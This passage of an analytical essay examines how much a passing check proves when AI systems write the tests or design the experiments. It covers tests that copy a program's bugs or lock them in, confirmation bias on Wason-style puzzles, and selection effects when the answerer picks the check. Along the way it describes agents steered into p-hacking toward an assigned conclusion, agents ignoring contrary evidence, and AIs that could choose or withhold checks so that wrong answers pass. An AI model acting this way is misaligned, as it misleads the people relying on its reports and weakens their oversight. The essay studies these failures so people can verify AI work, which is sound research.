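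The rates are also averages over tasks, and the ratio for any one task could be very different. GPT-5.6-sol's suite rejected every wrong patch on 47.66% of tasks, but on the rest it let through up to 22% of wrong patches on average. A developer with a single task usually can't tell which group it belongs to. The balance between accepting wrong patches and rejecting right ones also varies with the collection of tasks. On tasks from DeepSWE, one of the three collections that Lu and colleagues drew on, the suites rejected 96.82% of wrong patches and accepted 34.26% of right ones, for a ratio of at least 10.8. On a collection of tasks in several programming languages, they rejected 82.57% of wrong patches and accepted 79.19% of right ones, for a ratio of at least 4.5.

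A patch counts as right here if it passes the official tests, which can be arbitrary. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that wouldn't start if its user listed several network addresses under a certain setting. GPT-5.6-sol's suite didn't check the order of the addresses, but the official tests do, so the suite accepted a patch that officially counts as wrong. The suite also required an error message if the list was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch that officially counts as right. The bug report mentions neither point. At least some of the measured mistakes are therefore disagreements about what the program should do, and the true rates could be better or worse than the measured ones.

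Failing on the buggy program is weak evidence that a suite can tell right patches from wrong ones. The same suite failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix, but it accepted only 49.1% of the right patches for the task and rejected only 66.2% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for a pass may therefore be as low as 1.5.

All these figures describe fairly hard tasks, because Lu and colleagues removed those whose bug the test-writing agents could consistently reproduce. They also found that training on better examples helps. They trained a small model on test-writing sessions picked for how well the tests sorted right patches from wrong ones, and it rejected 64.37% of wrong patches and accepted 50.27% of right ones. A model trained on the same amount of material, picked using only the buggy program and the reference fix, rejected 59.00% of wrong patches and accepted 43.98%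 of right ones.

### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Lu and colleagues used one fixed pool of patches from many models, so their figures don't measure how an agent's tests perform on its own patches. When an agent writes both the patch and the tests, both may contain the same mistake, which would violate the independence assumption in Aksu's proof.

A typical test consists of an input and the output that the program should produce. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but its program gives one only on orders above 100. An order of exactly 100 euros is the best input for exposing this mistake, but the test also needs the right expected output. Someone who writes the test from the shop's description will expect a discount, and the test will fail. Someone who writes it by reading the program may expect the full price, and then the test will pass despite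 the mistake.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote programs for short Python tasks, and the researchers kept faulty programs that ran normally and failed no more than half of the reference tests. If a model wrote several such programs for one task, they kept only the hardest to catch. The same model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation, after the faulty program, or in a fresh conversation with only the task description. Tests written after the program detected about 14% of the faults, and those written from the description alone detected about 25%. The difference was statistically significant for all five models and ranged from about 8 to 18 percentage points.

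In another comparison, they started a fresh conversation each time and varied only what the model could see. Adding the faulty program to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the program lowered it by only another 1.9 points. The models apparently relied on the program to determine what it should do. Asking them to reason step by step, or to question and correct their own tests, didn't remove the disadvantage of seeing the program.

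The number of tests and their line coverage would not have revealed the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the program and had to verify its own work, and 4,374 when it saw only the description, but the smaller set detected more faults. With either method, the tests executed over 97% of the lines in the programs. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs. Tests written from the description often did worse on this measure than tests written with the program visible, so their advantage seems to come from their expected outputs.

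Even the better method missed three quarters of these faults. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found still lower detection rates in a larger collection of 6,066 faulty programs by the same five models. Their test suites contained an input that triggered the fault for roughly a third of the programs, but an expected output that exposed it for only 1% to 2%.

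Hamidi and colleagues then tried to correct the suites. For the tests whose inputs brought out a fault, they had models work out the expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the faulty program. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the most improved case it went from 1% to 28.6%, so even those corrected suites missed about 70% of the faults. This is discouraging because the researchers had used the correct program to find the revealing inputs, which nobody could do in practice. The result is also hard to interpret, because the gains came only in suites selected for exposing small artificial faults, not in those selected for how much of the program they execute. The researchers explain this difference by saying that the correction changed only the expected outputs, but whether a test detects a fault depends on those outputs.

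Both groups deliberately studied faults that are difficult to catch. Hamidi and colleagues began with 73,785 faulty programs and excluded 43,272, or 59%, because tests caught them too easily. An agent's tests will therefore miss a much smaller share of all its mistakes than these detection rates suggest. But the missed mistakes are the ones that matter to someone who sees the tests pass, because the easy ones would have made the tests fail.

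### Tests that protect the error

A test that repeats a program's mistake can do harm long after it first passes. Developers rerun *regression tests* after every change to check whether something that used to work has broken. If one of these tests expects a faulty output, it will fail when somebody fixes the fault.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) looked for such tests in 145 past changes to the widely used Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in the changed code and kept those that the library's own tests missed but a test written to find them could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a regression test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one, and the researchers ran each test on both versions.

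| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault (fails on the faulty version only) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Enforces the fault (fails on the correct version only) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In all three libraries, there were between 3.5 and 6.5 tests that enforced a fault for every test that revealed one. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a condition so that an ordinary function call produced an error, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred.

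Much of the imbalance comes from how the tools work. Like most generators of regression tests, the one in this study treats the program as correct. If a test fails, the model sees the result and revises the test, for up to six turns. Existing tools discard a test that still fails after that. Under this rule, no accepted test can reveal a fault in the program it was written for, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The table includes a few fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that the tools would have discarded. The researchers suggest that tools should report such failures as possible faults in the program.

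The tests that enforced the planted faults also lasted. Charoosaei and colleagues carried each fault and its test through the later changes in the library's history. At the end, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed with the fault and failed without it, and most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the relevant code. The libraries' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A developer who repairs one of the remaining faults will see a test fail and may well conclude that the repair was wrong.

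The planted faults were artificial, and some were cruder than the mistakes programmers really make. Charoosaei and colleagues also tested only one small model. A stronger model might detect more faults, but it would have no way to report them as long as the tool requires tests to pass.

### Do agents that test more fix more bugs?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from late 2025 and found no clear sign that those that write more tests fix more bugs. If agents' tests were good at exposing wrong patches, we would expect such a link, other things being equal. Of the same 500 tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files for 97.6% and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

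Models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four of them. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it began to do so on 93.2% of the tasks and again solved 359 of the 500, with 27 newly solved and 27 newly failed. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it solved 13 fewer tasks and used about half as many input tokens. The number of solved tasks did not change significantly for any of the four models. But each model tried each task only once per instruction, and the confidence interval for Kimi's change runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so tests may have helped it somewhat.

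Many of these test files contained few checks in the strict sense. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved and wrote tests for, it wrote an average of about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that compare a value with a requirement. Printed values can help an agent understand a program, but they have no pass criterion, so the agent decides whether the output looks right after seeing it.

An agent can also rely on the project's existing tests, but a patch that passes them may still be wrong. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models on similar tasks. In about 30% of the runs where the agent used a standard test command on its patch and saw only passes, the patch failed the hidden tests that decide whether a task counts as solved.

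Whether 30% is a lot depends on how often the agents would have failed anyway. Yang and colleagues' main model, Qwen3.6-27B, failed to produce a correct patch at any point in 30% of its runs with one of their two agent programs. The passing tests may therefore have added very little evidence that the patches were correct, although the two figures cover different sets of runs.

### What about laboratory and field experiments?

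None of these researchers studied checks outside software, and there is little reason to expect the same rates in a laboratory. Experiments can pass falsely for reasons that are mostly absent in software, such as small samples, noisy instruments and contaminated controls, so the software results contain almost no information about them. When Xu and Wu reran the checks that had passed, only 15 gave a different result on the same program. At the factory, by contrast, random variation between batches makes Check 1 pass a harmless reagent half the time, even if the AI has understood the problem perfectly.

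The cause of the shared mistakes may not apply to proposed experiments either. A coding agent can copy the expected output from the program it is testing, or revise its test until the program passes, but an AI that proposes an experiment before anyone has run it can't copy the result. It could still choose an experiment whose outcome a rival answer predicts equally well. Seeing its own answer first might make that more likely, but the studies of tests written after the code aren't evidence either way.

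Repeating the measurement for experiments would also be much harder. Xu and Wu had a program they knew contained the bug, a fix by the developers, and replays that took seconds. To do the same for Check 2, the managers would need a factory where they already know the reagent is harmless, and would have to make eighteen batches there for every replay. For a proposed treatment of macular degeneration, nobody has the equivalent of the developers' fix until the clinical trials are over.

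## Do AI systems look for evidence against their own hypotheses?

Researchers can study how an AI tests its guesses by giving it a puzzle whose answer they know. This is an alternative to rerunning the AI's laboratory experiments on a known wrong answer, which is rarely feasible. Psychologists have studied people with such puzzles since 1960, and several groups have recently adapted them for language models.

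### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The rule was that the three numbers must be in increasing order. To discover it, the students wrote down three numbers of their own and their reason for choosing them, and he told them whether the numbers fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

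Most students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that increase by 2. A student with that hypothesis who tries 8, 10, 12 will hear that it fits, but would hear the same if the rule were any increasing numbers. The true and false pass rates are both 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and more triples of this kind wouldn't help distinguish the two rules. Trying 2, 4, 7 would severely test the student's hypothesis against the broader rule, because the numbers increase, but not by 2.

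Six students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Wason counted how often each student's triples conflicted with the reasons they had given, and divided this by how often the triples agreed with those reasons. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22, of whom 15 had not tried any conflicting triples. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule (8.0 on average, against 3.7), so their success may have come partly from patience. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases.

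### When a test that fits the hypothesis can refute it

Psychologists came to call this behaviour *confirmation bias*. Klayman and Ha argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that it is often a reasonable strategy that happens to fail in Wason's task.

Imagine a sheet of paper that contains every possible triple, with two circles drawn on it. One circle holds the triples that fit the hypothesis, and the other holds those that fit the true rule. A *positive test* picks a triple inside the hypothesis circle, and refutes the hypothesis if that triple lies outside the rule circle. A *negative test* picks a triple outside the hypothesis circle, and refutes the hypothesis if that triple lies inside the rule circle. For the hypothesis "increasing by 2", three arrangements are possible if the hypothesis is wrong:

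| True rule | The circles | Positive test that refutes | Negative test that refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Hypothesis inside rule | None | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partial overlap | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Rule inside hypothesis | 1, 3, 5 | None |

Wason deliberately gave his students a problem of the type in the first row, where positive tests can never refute the hypothesis. In the last row, someone who followed the advice to try only triples that don't fit their hypothesis would never find the mistake.

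People usually don't know which row they are in, but they may know how common the property is. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have it, and suppose that the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases. Klayman and Ha show that the probability of refuting the hypothesis with a positive test, *z*⁺, and with a negative one, *z*⁻, are then related by

$$\frac{z^+}{z^-} \approx \frac{1-p}{p}$$

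Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who has it picks out 100 people, 60 of whom are ill. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out has a 40% chance of exposing an error. Examining anyone else has a 4.4% chance (40 in 900), about a ninth as high. When a property is rare, testing cases where the hypothesis predicts it is therefore usually the better way to refute the hypothesis. Popper advised running the tests most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong. These may be positive tests, which examine cases where the hypothesis predicts the property, or negative tests, which examine the other cases.

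### Language models and hidden rules

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of these both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it replies, and counted each version separately, for a total of eleven. Each model played 80 episodes with hidden rules such as "all odd" or "the last number is the smallest". In each episode, the model started from a triple that fitted the rule, then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple for 45 turns. The researchers counted an episode as a success if any guess was right.

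They called a test compatible if the triple fitted the model's current guess and incompatible if it didn't. Without help, the models proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 incompatible tests for every compatible one, and their success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. However, the three models that ran in both modes did better with thinking even though their ratios fell:

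| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of how well a model tests its guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues accept Klayman and Ha's point but say that the hidden rules in their own study are generally broad. Some of those rules, however, are very narrow, such as "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers". If the hidden rule is "all prime numbers", a model that sees 97, 67, 37 and guesses "decreasing numbers" can refute its guess with the compatible triple 9, 6, 4, which fits the guess but breaks the rule.

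The researchers then tried two prompts based on studies of people. With Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one feature of an earlier triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. With Dual-Goal, it has to find two rules, one for triples labelled DAX and one for the rest, labelled MED. In a 1980 study of people, this labelling greatly improved success even though participants made fewer negative tests, because they tested each rule with examples that fitted it.

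The prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these averages match only the six configurations with thinking. The other five averaged about 19% without the prompts, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from seeking contrary evidence, because Think-in-Opposites teaches a method for finding out which features matter as well. It raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59%, while the model's ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37.

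Training could partly replace the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed when given the prompt. Without it, the trained models did about as well on Wason's task as the original models did with it. They also improved on the Blicket test, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine, but by less than the original models did with the prompt. With up to five retries, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% of problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 33% for the original. The gain for Qwen3-32B was small and not statistically significant.

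### Newer models

Newer models have since superseded all of these. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested twelve models, several of them more recent, on puzzles with words instead of numbers. For example, a model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". Its first hypothesis will usually be too narrow, as it was for Wason's students.

GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the 100 puzzles, and only 27% of its tests were positive. For models without long reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and none of these models solved more than 41% of the puzzles. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. Negative tests are usually the only useful ones in these puzzles, so these results are better evidence that the stronger models chose suitable tests than a high ratio on Jhaveri and colleagues' mixture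 of rules would be.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also used another model to judge how each hypothesis was related to the true rule, which let them count the tests that refuted a wrong hypothesis. The average share of such tests ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.2-Chat reached 49.5%, but being willing to refute a hypothesis doesn't help much if the model never considers the right one. In 92% of the puzzles GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had tried at least one hypothesis about spelling, such as that all the words began with the same letter.

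Models can also be overconfident in their hypotheses. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) had models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 play Eleusis, a card game in which each card tests a hidden rule. When the models gave their current hypothesis an 80% chance of being right, it was often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated.

More recent models still had trouble finding hidden rules. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 won 50 of 70 text games whose mechanisms players had to discover, while every game had at least one human winner. *Schema* (2026) improved GPT-6 Astra's play on similar games with software that has the model write its hypotheses as programs. The software's developers found that the model then tested its hypotheses more systematically.

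### Experiments with a flawed simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) is a more realistic evaluation that covers the newest models. AI agents had to measure the thermal properties of a simulated plate. Each agent received one heating experiment, designed up to four more, and fitted the results with a supplied simulator. It then gave a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In 38 of the 93 tasks, unknown to the agents, the simulator left out some real physics, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that changes with temperature.

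A flawed simulator can fit the data almost perfectly and still give the wrong properties. In one example, the conductivity from the best fit was 12% too low. The agents also had to predict a measurement they couldn't make. On these 38 tasks, the true value always fell within the ranges that GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models gave, even when the models had the properties wrong. A successful prediction was therefore almost no evidence that the reported properties were right.

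Varying the heating is a better test. If conductivity changes with temperature, gentle and strong heating will give different values, which exposes the simulator's mistake. In one practice task, Opus 5.5 used only strong heating and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The true value was 0.70. Astra added gentle heating and reported 0.70. On the 38 tasks, at default settings, the differences were large:

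| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true value | 99% | 94% | 62% |
| Runs with a gentle-heating experiment | 50% | 70% | 8% |
| Runs that named the missing physics | 89% | 66% | 35% |

The other six models' ranges contained the true value 20% to 56% of the time. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference. When Weston and colleagues described Astra's strategy to these models, Opus's typical error fell by a factor of 2.5. But its ranges also narrowed, and the share that contained the true value rose by only 4 percentage points.

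More reasoning helped much more. At its second-highest setting, Opus wrote about 13 times as much text, and its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time. But at the highest setting, it still used gentle heating in only 18% of runs. It improved mostly by getting better at deciding which data to trust. Longer reasoning had also improved the Qwen3 models' answers on Wason's task, even though a smaller share of their tests conflicted with their guesses.

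### Do research agents let results change their minds?

Agents doing longer research tasks often don't test their hypotheses at all. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Claude labeled the reasoning steps in a sample of the runs, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

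In 53% of the sampled runs, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing any experiment to test it. The figure was 63% in domains that depend on testing hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. In only 7% of runs did the agent apply several independent tests to one hypothesis. Agents changed their hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26% of runs, but this number is hard to interpret, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to abandon it.

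Running many tests isn't enough either. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gave GPT-5.5 three questions about crystal structures. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. They then required the agent to give each hypothesis a probability and change it only in response to recorded evidence. Some hypotheses were overturned, but every one that started above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi say that either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or its tests weren't severe enough to overturn them. Giving the agent a plausible hypothesis known to be false would help show which explanation is right.

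External checks could catch some of these mistakes, but Ding and colleagues found few such checks. Only one of nine systems that ran the whole research cycle on their own had an externally validated check inside the cycle, and that system predated language models. *Into the Unknown* (2026) inspected 64 submissions from nine newer agents by hand and found that agents repeatedly took limited checks as proof that they had met much broader requirements.

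Even a severe test is of little use if the agent ignores a failure. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence for the accepted answers to biology tasks. Agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but most agents that kept the answer never mentioned a conflict. If an agent ran the factory's Check 2 and disregarded 30% of failures, the false pass rate would rise from 0.017 to about 0.31, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 58 to about 3.

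Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents mainly search for ways a claim could fail. This would address many of these problems, but a badly designed test can also make a correct hypothesis look false. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that reported a hypothesis as refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had made. Accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data, which had much larger signals to detect. The agent wrote that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the possibility for reasons that didn't address it.

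## What does a pass prove when the answerer chose the test?

Suppose an AI runs fourteen independent checks on its answer, each with a false pass rate of 5%, and shows people one that passed. If the answer is wrong, the probability that at least one of the checks passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

The check people see has a severity of 0.95, but the procedure that selected it has a severity of 0.49. This is why Mayo applies severity to the whole method. In *Severe Testing*, she uses the term *biasing selection effects* for ways of choosing data, hypotheses or test criteria that lower a method's severity or make it impossible to assess.

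If a right answer passes each check with probability 0.8, it will almost certainly pass at least one of the fourteen, while a wrong answer will do so with probability 0.51. The likelihood ratio of the pass is then about 1/0.51, or 2, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.66. If the AI had run only one check, the ratio would be 0.8/0.05 = 16, and the probability would rise to 0.94. The results that the AI left out matter much more. A right answer would pass about eleven of the fourteen checks, so if the other thirteen failed, the answer is almost certainly wrong.

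The usual fix, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the allowed false pass rate by the number of checks. If each of fourteen checks has a false pass rate of 0.05/14, or 0.36%, the chance that at least one passes falsely is just under 5%. But people can only make this correction if they know how many checks the AI ran.

### Choosing without seeing the results

Picking the best of fourteen results is like firing at a wall, drawing a target around the tightest cluster of holes and presenting it as proof of good aim. People can prevent this by looking at every result, or by choosing one check before anyone runs it.

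Neither precaution works against an AI that can predict which checks its answer will pass. Suppose a wrong answer contains one of ten equally probable errors, and ten checks are available, each of which misses a different error and catches the other nine. A check picked at random has a false pass rate of 0.1. If the AI correctly suspects which error its answer contains and proposes the check that misses it, the rate is 1. The AI has still run only one check and reported it honestly, and the check's severity averaged over the ten errors is still 0.9.

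An AI can make the same choice innocently when its check rests on the same mistaken belief as its answer. If it doesn't know that residue builds up in the factory's production line, it won't consider a dirty line as the cause of the lost yield or ask staff to clean the line before they make both sets of batches. Coding agents have the same kind of problem when their tests repeat the program's mistake. Suppose one in five of the AI's wrong answers comes from a misunderstanding that also makes Check 2 pass. The false pass rate rises from 0.017 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.21, and the likelihood ratio falls from 58 to 4.6. Making the AI more honest wouldn't change these numbers, so somebody who doesn't share the belief has to examine the check.

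### Opposite conclusions from one survey

Fa and Culjak demonstrated how an agent can fit its analysis to a conclusion. They gave two agents, both running GPT-5.2-Codex, the same data from a US health survey of 2017–2018, including blood levels of vitamin D and a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. They told Agent A to support the hypothesis that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and Agent B to support the hypothesis that there is no association. Both agents had to use defensible methods, and both reached the conclusion they were told to reach:

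| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights people to represent the US population | Yes | No |
| Adjustments that the prompt suggested | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass, smoking | Age and sex, perhaps ethnicity |
| Change in score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| *p*-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

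The results conflict less than they seem to. Fa and Culjak give Agent A's estimate per 10 nmol/L and Agent B's per 1 nmol/L. In the same units, as above, A's estimate lies just inside B's interval. B's interval is more than twice as wide as A's, so B's analysis was less precise, and it doesn't rule out the association that A found. That association is tiny: a difference of 50 nmol/L corresponds to less than a quarter of a point on the questionnaire.

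The prompts steered each agent to a different analysis, so the demonstration doesn't show that the agents would have found these analyses themselves. With only one pair of agents, it also can't show how often they would succeed. But it does show how little a reader can learn from one finished analysis. Each prompt listed four optional changes, such as leaving out extreme values, which allow at least 16 analyses. Each also let the agent try another analysis if the first gave the wrong result. Someone who sees only Agent A's *p*-value of 0.0006 can't tell what the agent would have done if the data had come out differently.

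### An interested party designs the investigation

Someone who designs a test can benefit from making it weak, even if they hide nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing the forensic tests, and must by law report the full outcome. An AI that benefits when people accept its answers is in the prosecutor's position, and a right answer corresponds to a guilty defendant.

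Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one. He makes sure that every guilty defendant tests positive, because this adds convictions and also makes a positive result more convincing. Then he lets innocent defendants test positive as often as he can without losing the judge:

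$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7f} = 0.5, \qquad f = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

The judge now convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The investigation makes her no more accurate, because her verdict is right for 70% of defendants, the same as if she had acquitted them all.

If the judge demands a higher probability of guilt, the prosecutor has to design a more severe investigation. The highest false pass rate he can get away with comes from Bayes' rule solved for *f*, with *t* = 1:

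| Probability of guilt the judge demands | False pass rate | Severity | Defendants convicted | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 31.6% | 98.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 30.3% | 99.7% |

The judge's acceptance rule therefore sets the severity of the test, since the prosecutor has no reason to offer more than she demands. Even if a 0.5 probability of guilt would be enough for her, she does better by demanding 0.95, but only if she keeps to that rule. Once a result makes guilt 60% probable, she does better to convict than to acquit, and a prosecutor who expects her to convict will design a less severe investigation. A rule can also be too strict for any available check to meet. If the best check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, a pass raises the probability that an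 answer is right from 0.3 to only 0.81, so someone who demands 0.95 will never accept an answer.

In the model, the judge knows the design and the prosecutor reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this realistic where the law or a public registry enforces it. Major medical journals, for example, accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. They also prove that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor may withhold results but can't falsify them, provided the judge knows which investigation he carried out. If he says nothing about a test she knows he ran, she can assume the worst. The AI with fourteen checks can leave out thirteen without raising suspicion because nobody knows about them.

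### When people misjudge the design

Suppose the judge demands 0.95 and believes that the investigation has a false pass rate of 0.023, but the actual rate is 0.43. She thinks 95% of the people she convicts are guilty, when only half are. If the investigation is vacuous and she still believes in the 0.023, she convicts everyone, and 70% of them are innocent. In general, an error about the false pass rate carries over directly to the odds:

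$$\text{actual odds} = \text{believed odds} \times \frac{f_{\text{believed}}}{f_{\text{actual}}}$$

If people think a check is four times as strict as it is, an answer they consider 95% probable (odds of 19 to 1) really has odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of about 83%. Raising the acceptance threshold doesn't fix this, because people apply the threshold to their own inflated estimate. It may even give a designer more reason to look for checks that seem stricter than they are. An AI could come to propose such checks without intending to deceive. If developers train or select systems by how often people accept their answers, they will tend to favour systems whose checks look stricter than they are.

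### Thresholds for self-interested applicants

The prosecutor knows no more about the defendant's guilt than the judge does, but a drug company may know that its drug is useless and still pay for a trial in the hope of a lucky result. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones.

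If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million (0.05 × 100 − 10) and doesn't run the trial, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million and runs it. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are then useless. The test is equally severe in both cases, but the larger reward attracts companies with useless drugs, so an applicant's drug is less likely to work.

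To keep useless drugs away, the false pass rate must be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval:

$$f \le \frac{c}{b}$$

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derived this rule for a regulator who doesn't want to guess how many applicants have something worthwhile. His later paper *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) puts the ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last stage before a drug's approval, and far lower for very profitable drugs. Bates and colleagues use a trial cost of $50 million. At that cost, a useless drug that would be worth $10 billion if approved must have at most a 0.5% chance of passing. A useless drug would succeed in two trials with probability 0.000625, so requiring both successes deters bluffing unless approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials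 were enough, a company with a placebo worth $10 billion on approval could expect a profit of $444 million.

Tetenov points out that people in many fields can produce bad proposals almost without effort. An AI can do so even more cheaply, and it often doesn't pay for the test. At the factory, the managers pay for the eighteen batches, so *c* is zero for the AI and its developer, and no false pass rate above zero would deter a wrong answer. A penalty for failing could take the place of the cost. If acceptance is worth *b* to the developer and a failed check costs the developer *p*, submitting a wrong answer doesn't pay as long as

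$$\frac{p}{b} \ge \frac{f}{1-f}$$

To deter wrong answers, a penalty of 1.7% of the value of acceptance is enough with Check 2, but with Check 1 the penalty has to equal the full value. In both cases, the penalty can deter only wrong answers that the AI or its developer knows or suspects are wrong.

Tetenov shows that his rule also works for applicants who are unsure about their proposals if, among other conditions, the applicant's benefit doesn't rise too steeply with quality. In his counterexample, an applicant believes its innovation has only a 10% chance of being good, but would gain ten times as much from a good innovation as from one that makes no difference. Applying is then profitable, even though the regulator should expect the innovation to do harm on average.

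The rule also covers applicants who choose their own test, as long as the permitted false pass rate depends on the cost of that test. A cheaper test then has to be stricter. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, reaches a related conclusion about the number of tests. If testing another hypothesis costs as much as testing the first, no correction is necessary. If all the costs are fixed, so that further tests are free, something like the Bonferroni correction is appropriate. An AI that can run a fifteenth test for almost nothing is close to the fixed-cost case.

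Letting the answerer choose the test can even help once the false pass rate is limited. Bates and colleagues consider a regulator who accepts any test that stays within the limit *c*/*b*. A company that knows its drug works will choose the test most likely to show this, which approves the drug when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. So if people could verify the false pass rate, they could let an AI design its own check, and the AI would have a reason to make the true pass rate as high as possible. The prosecutor has no limit on *f*, so he raises it as far as the judge will tolerate.

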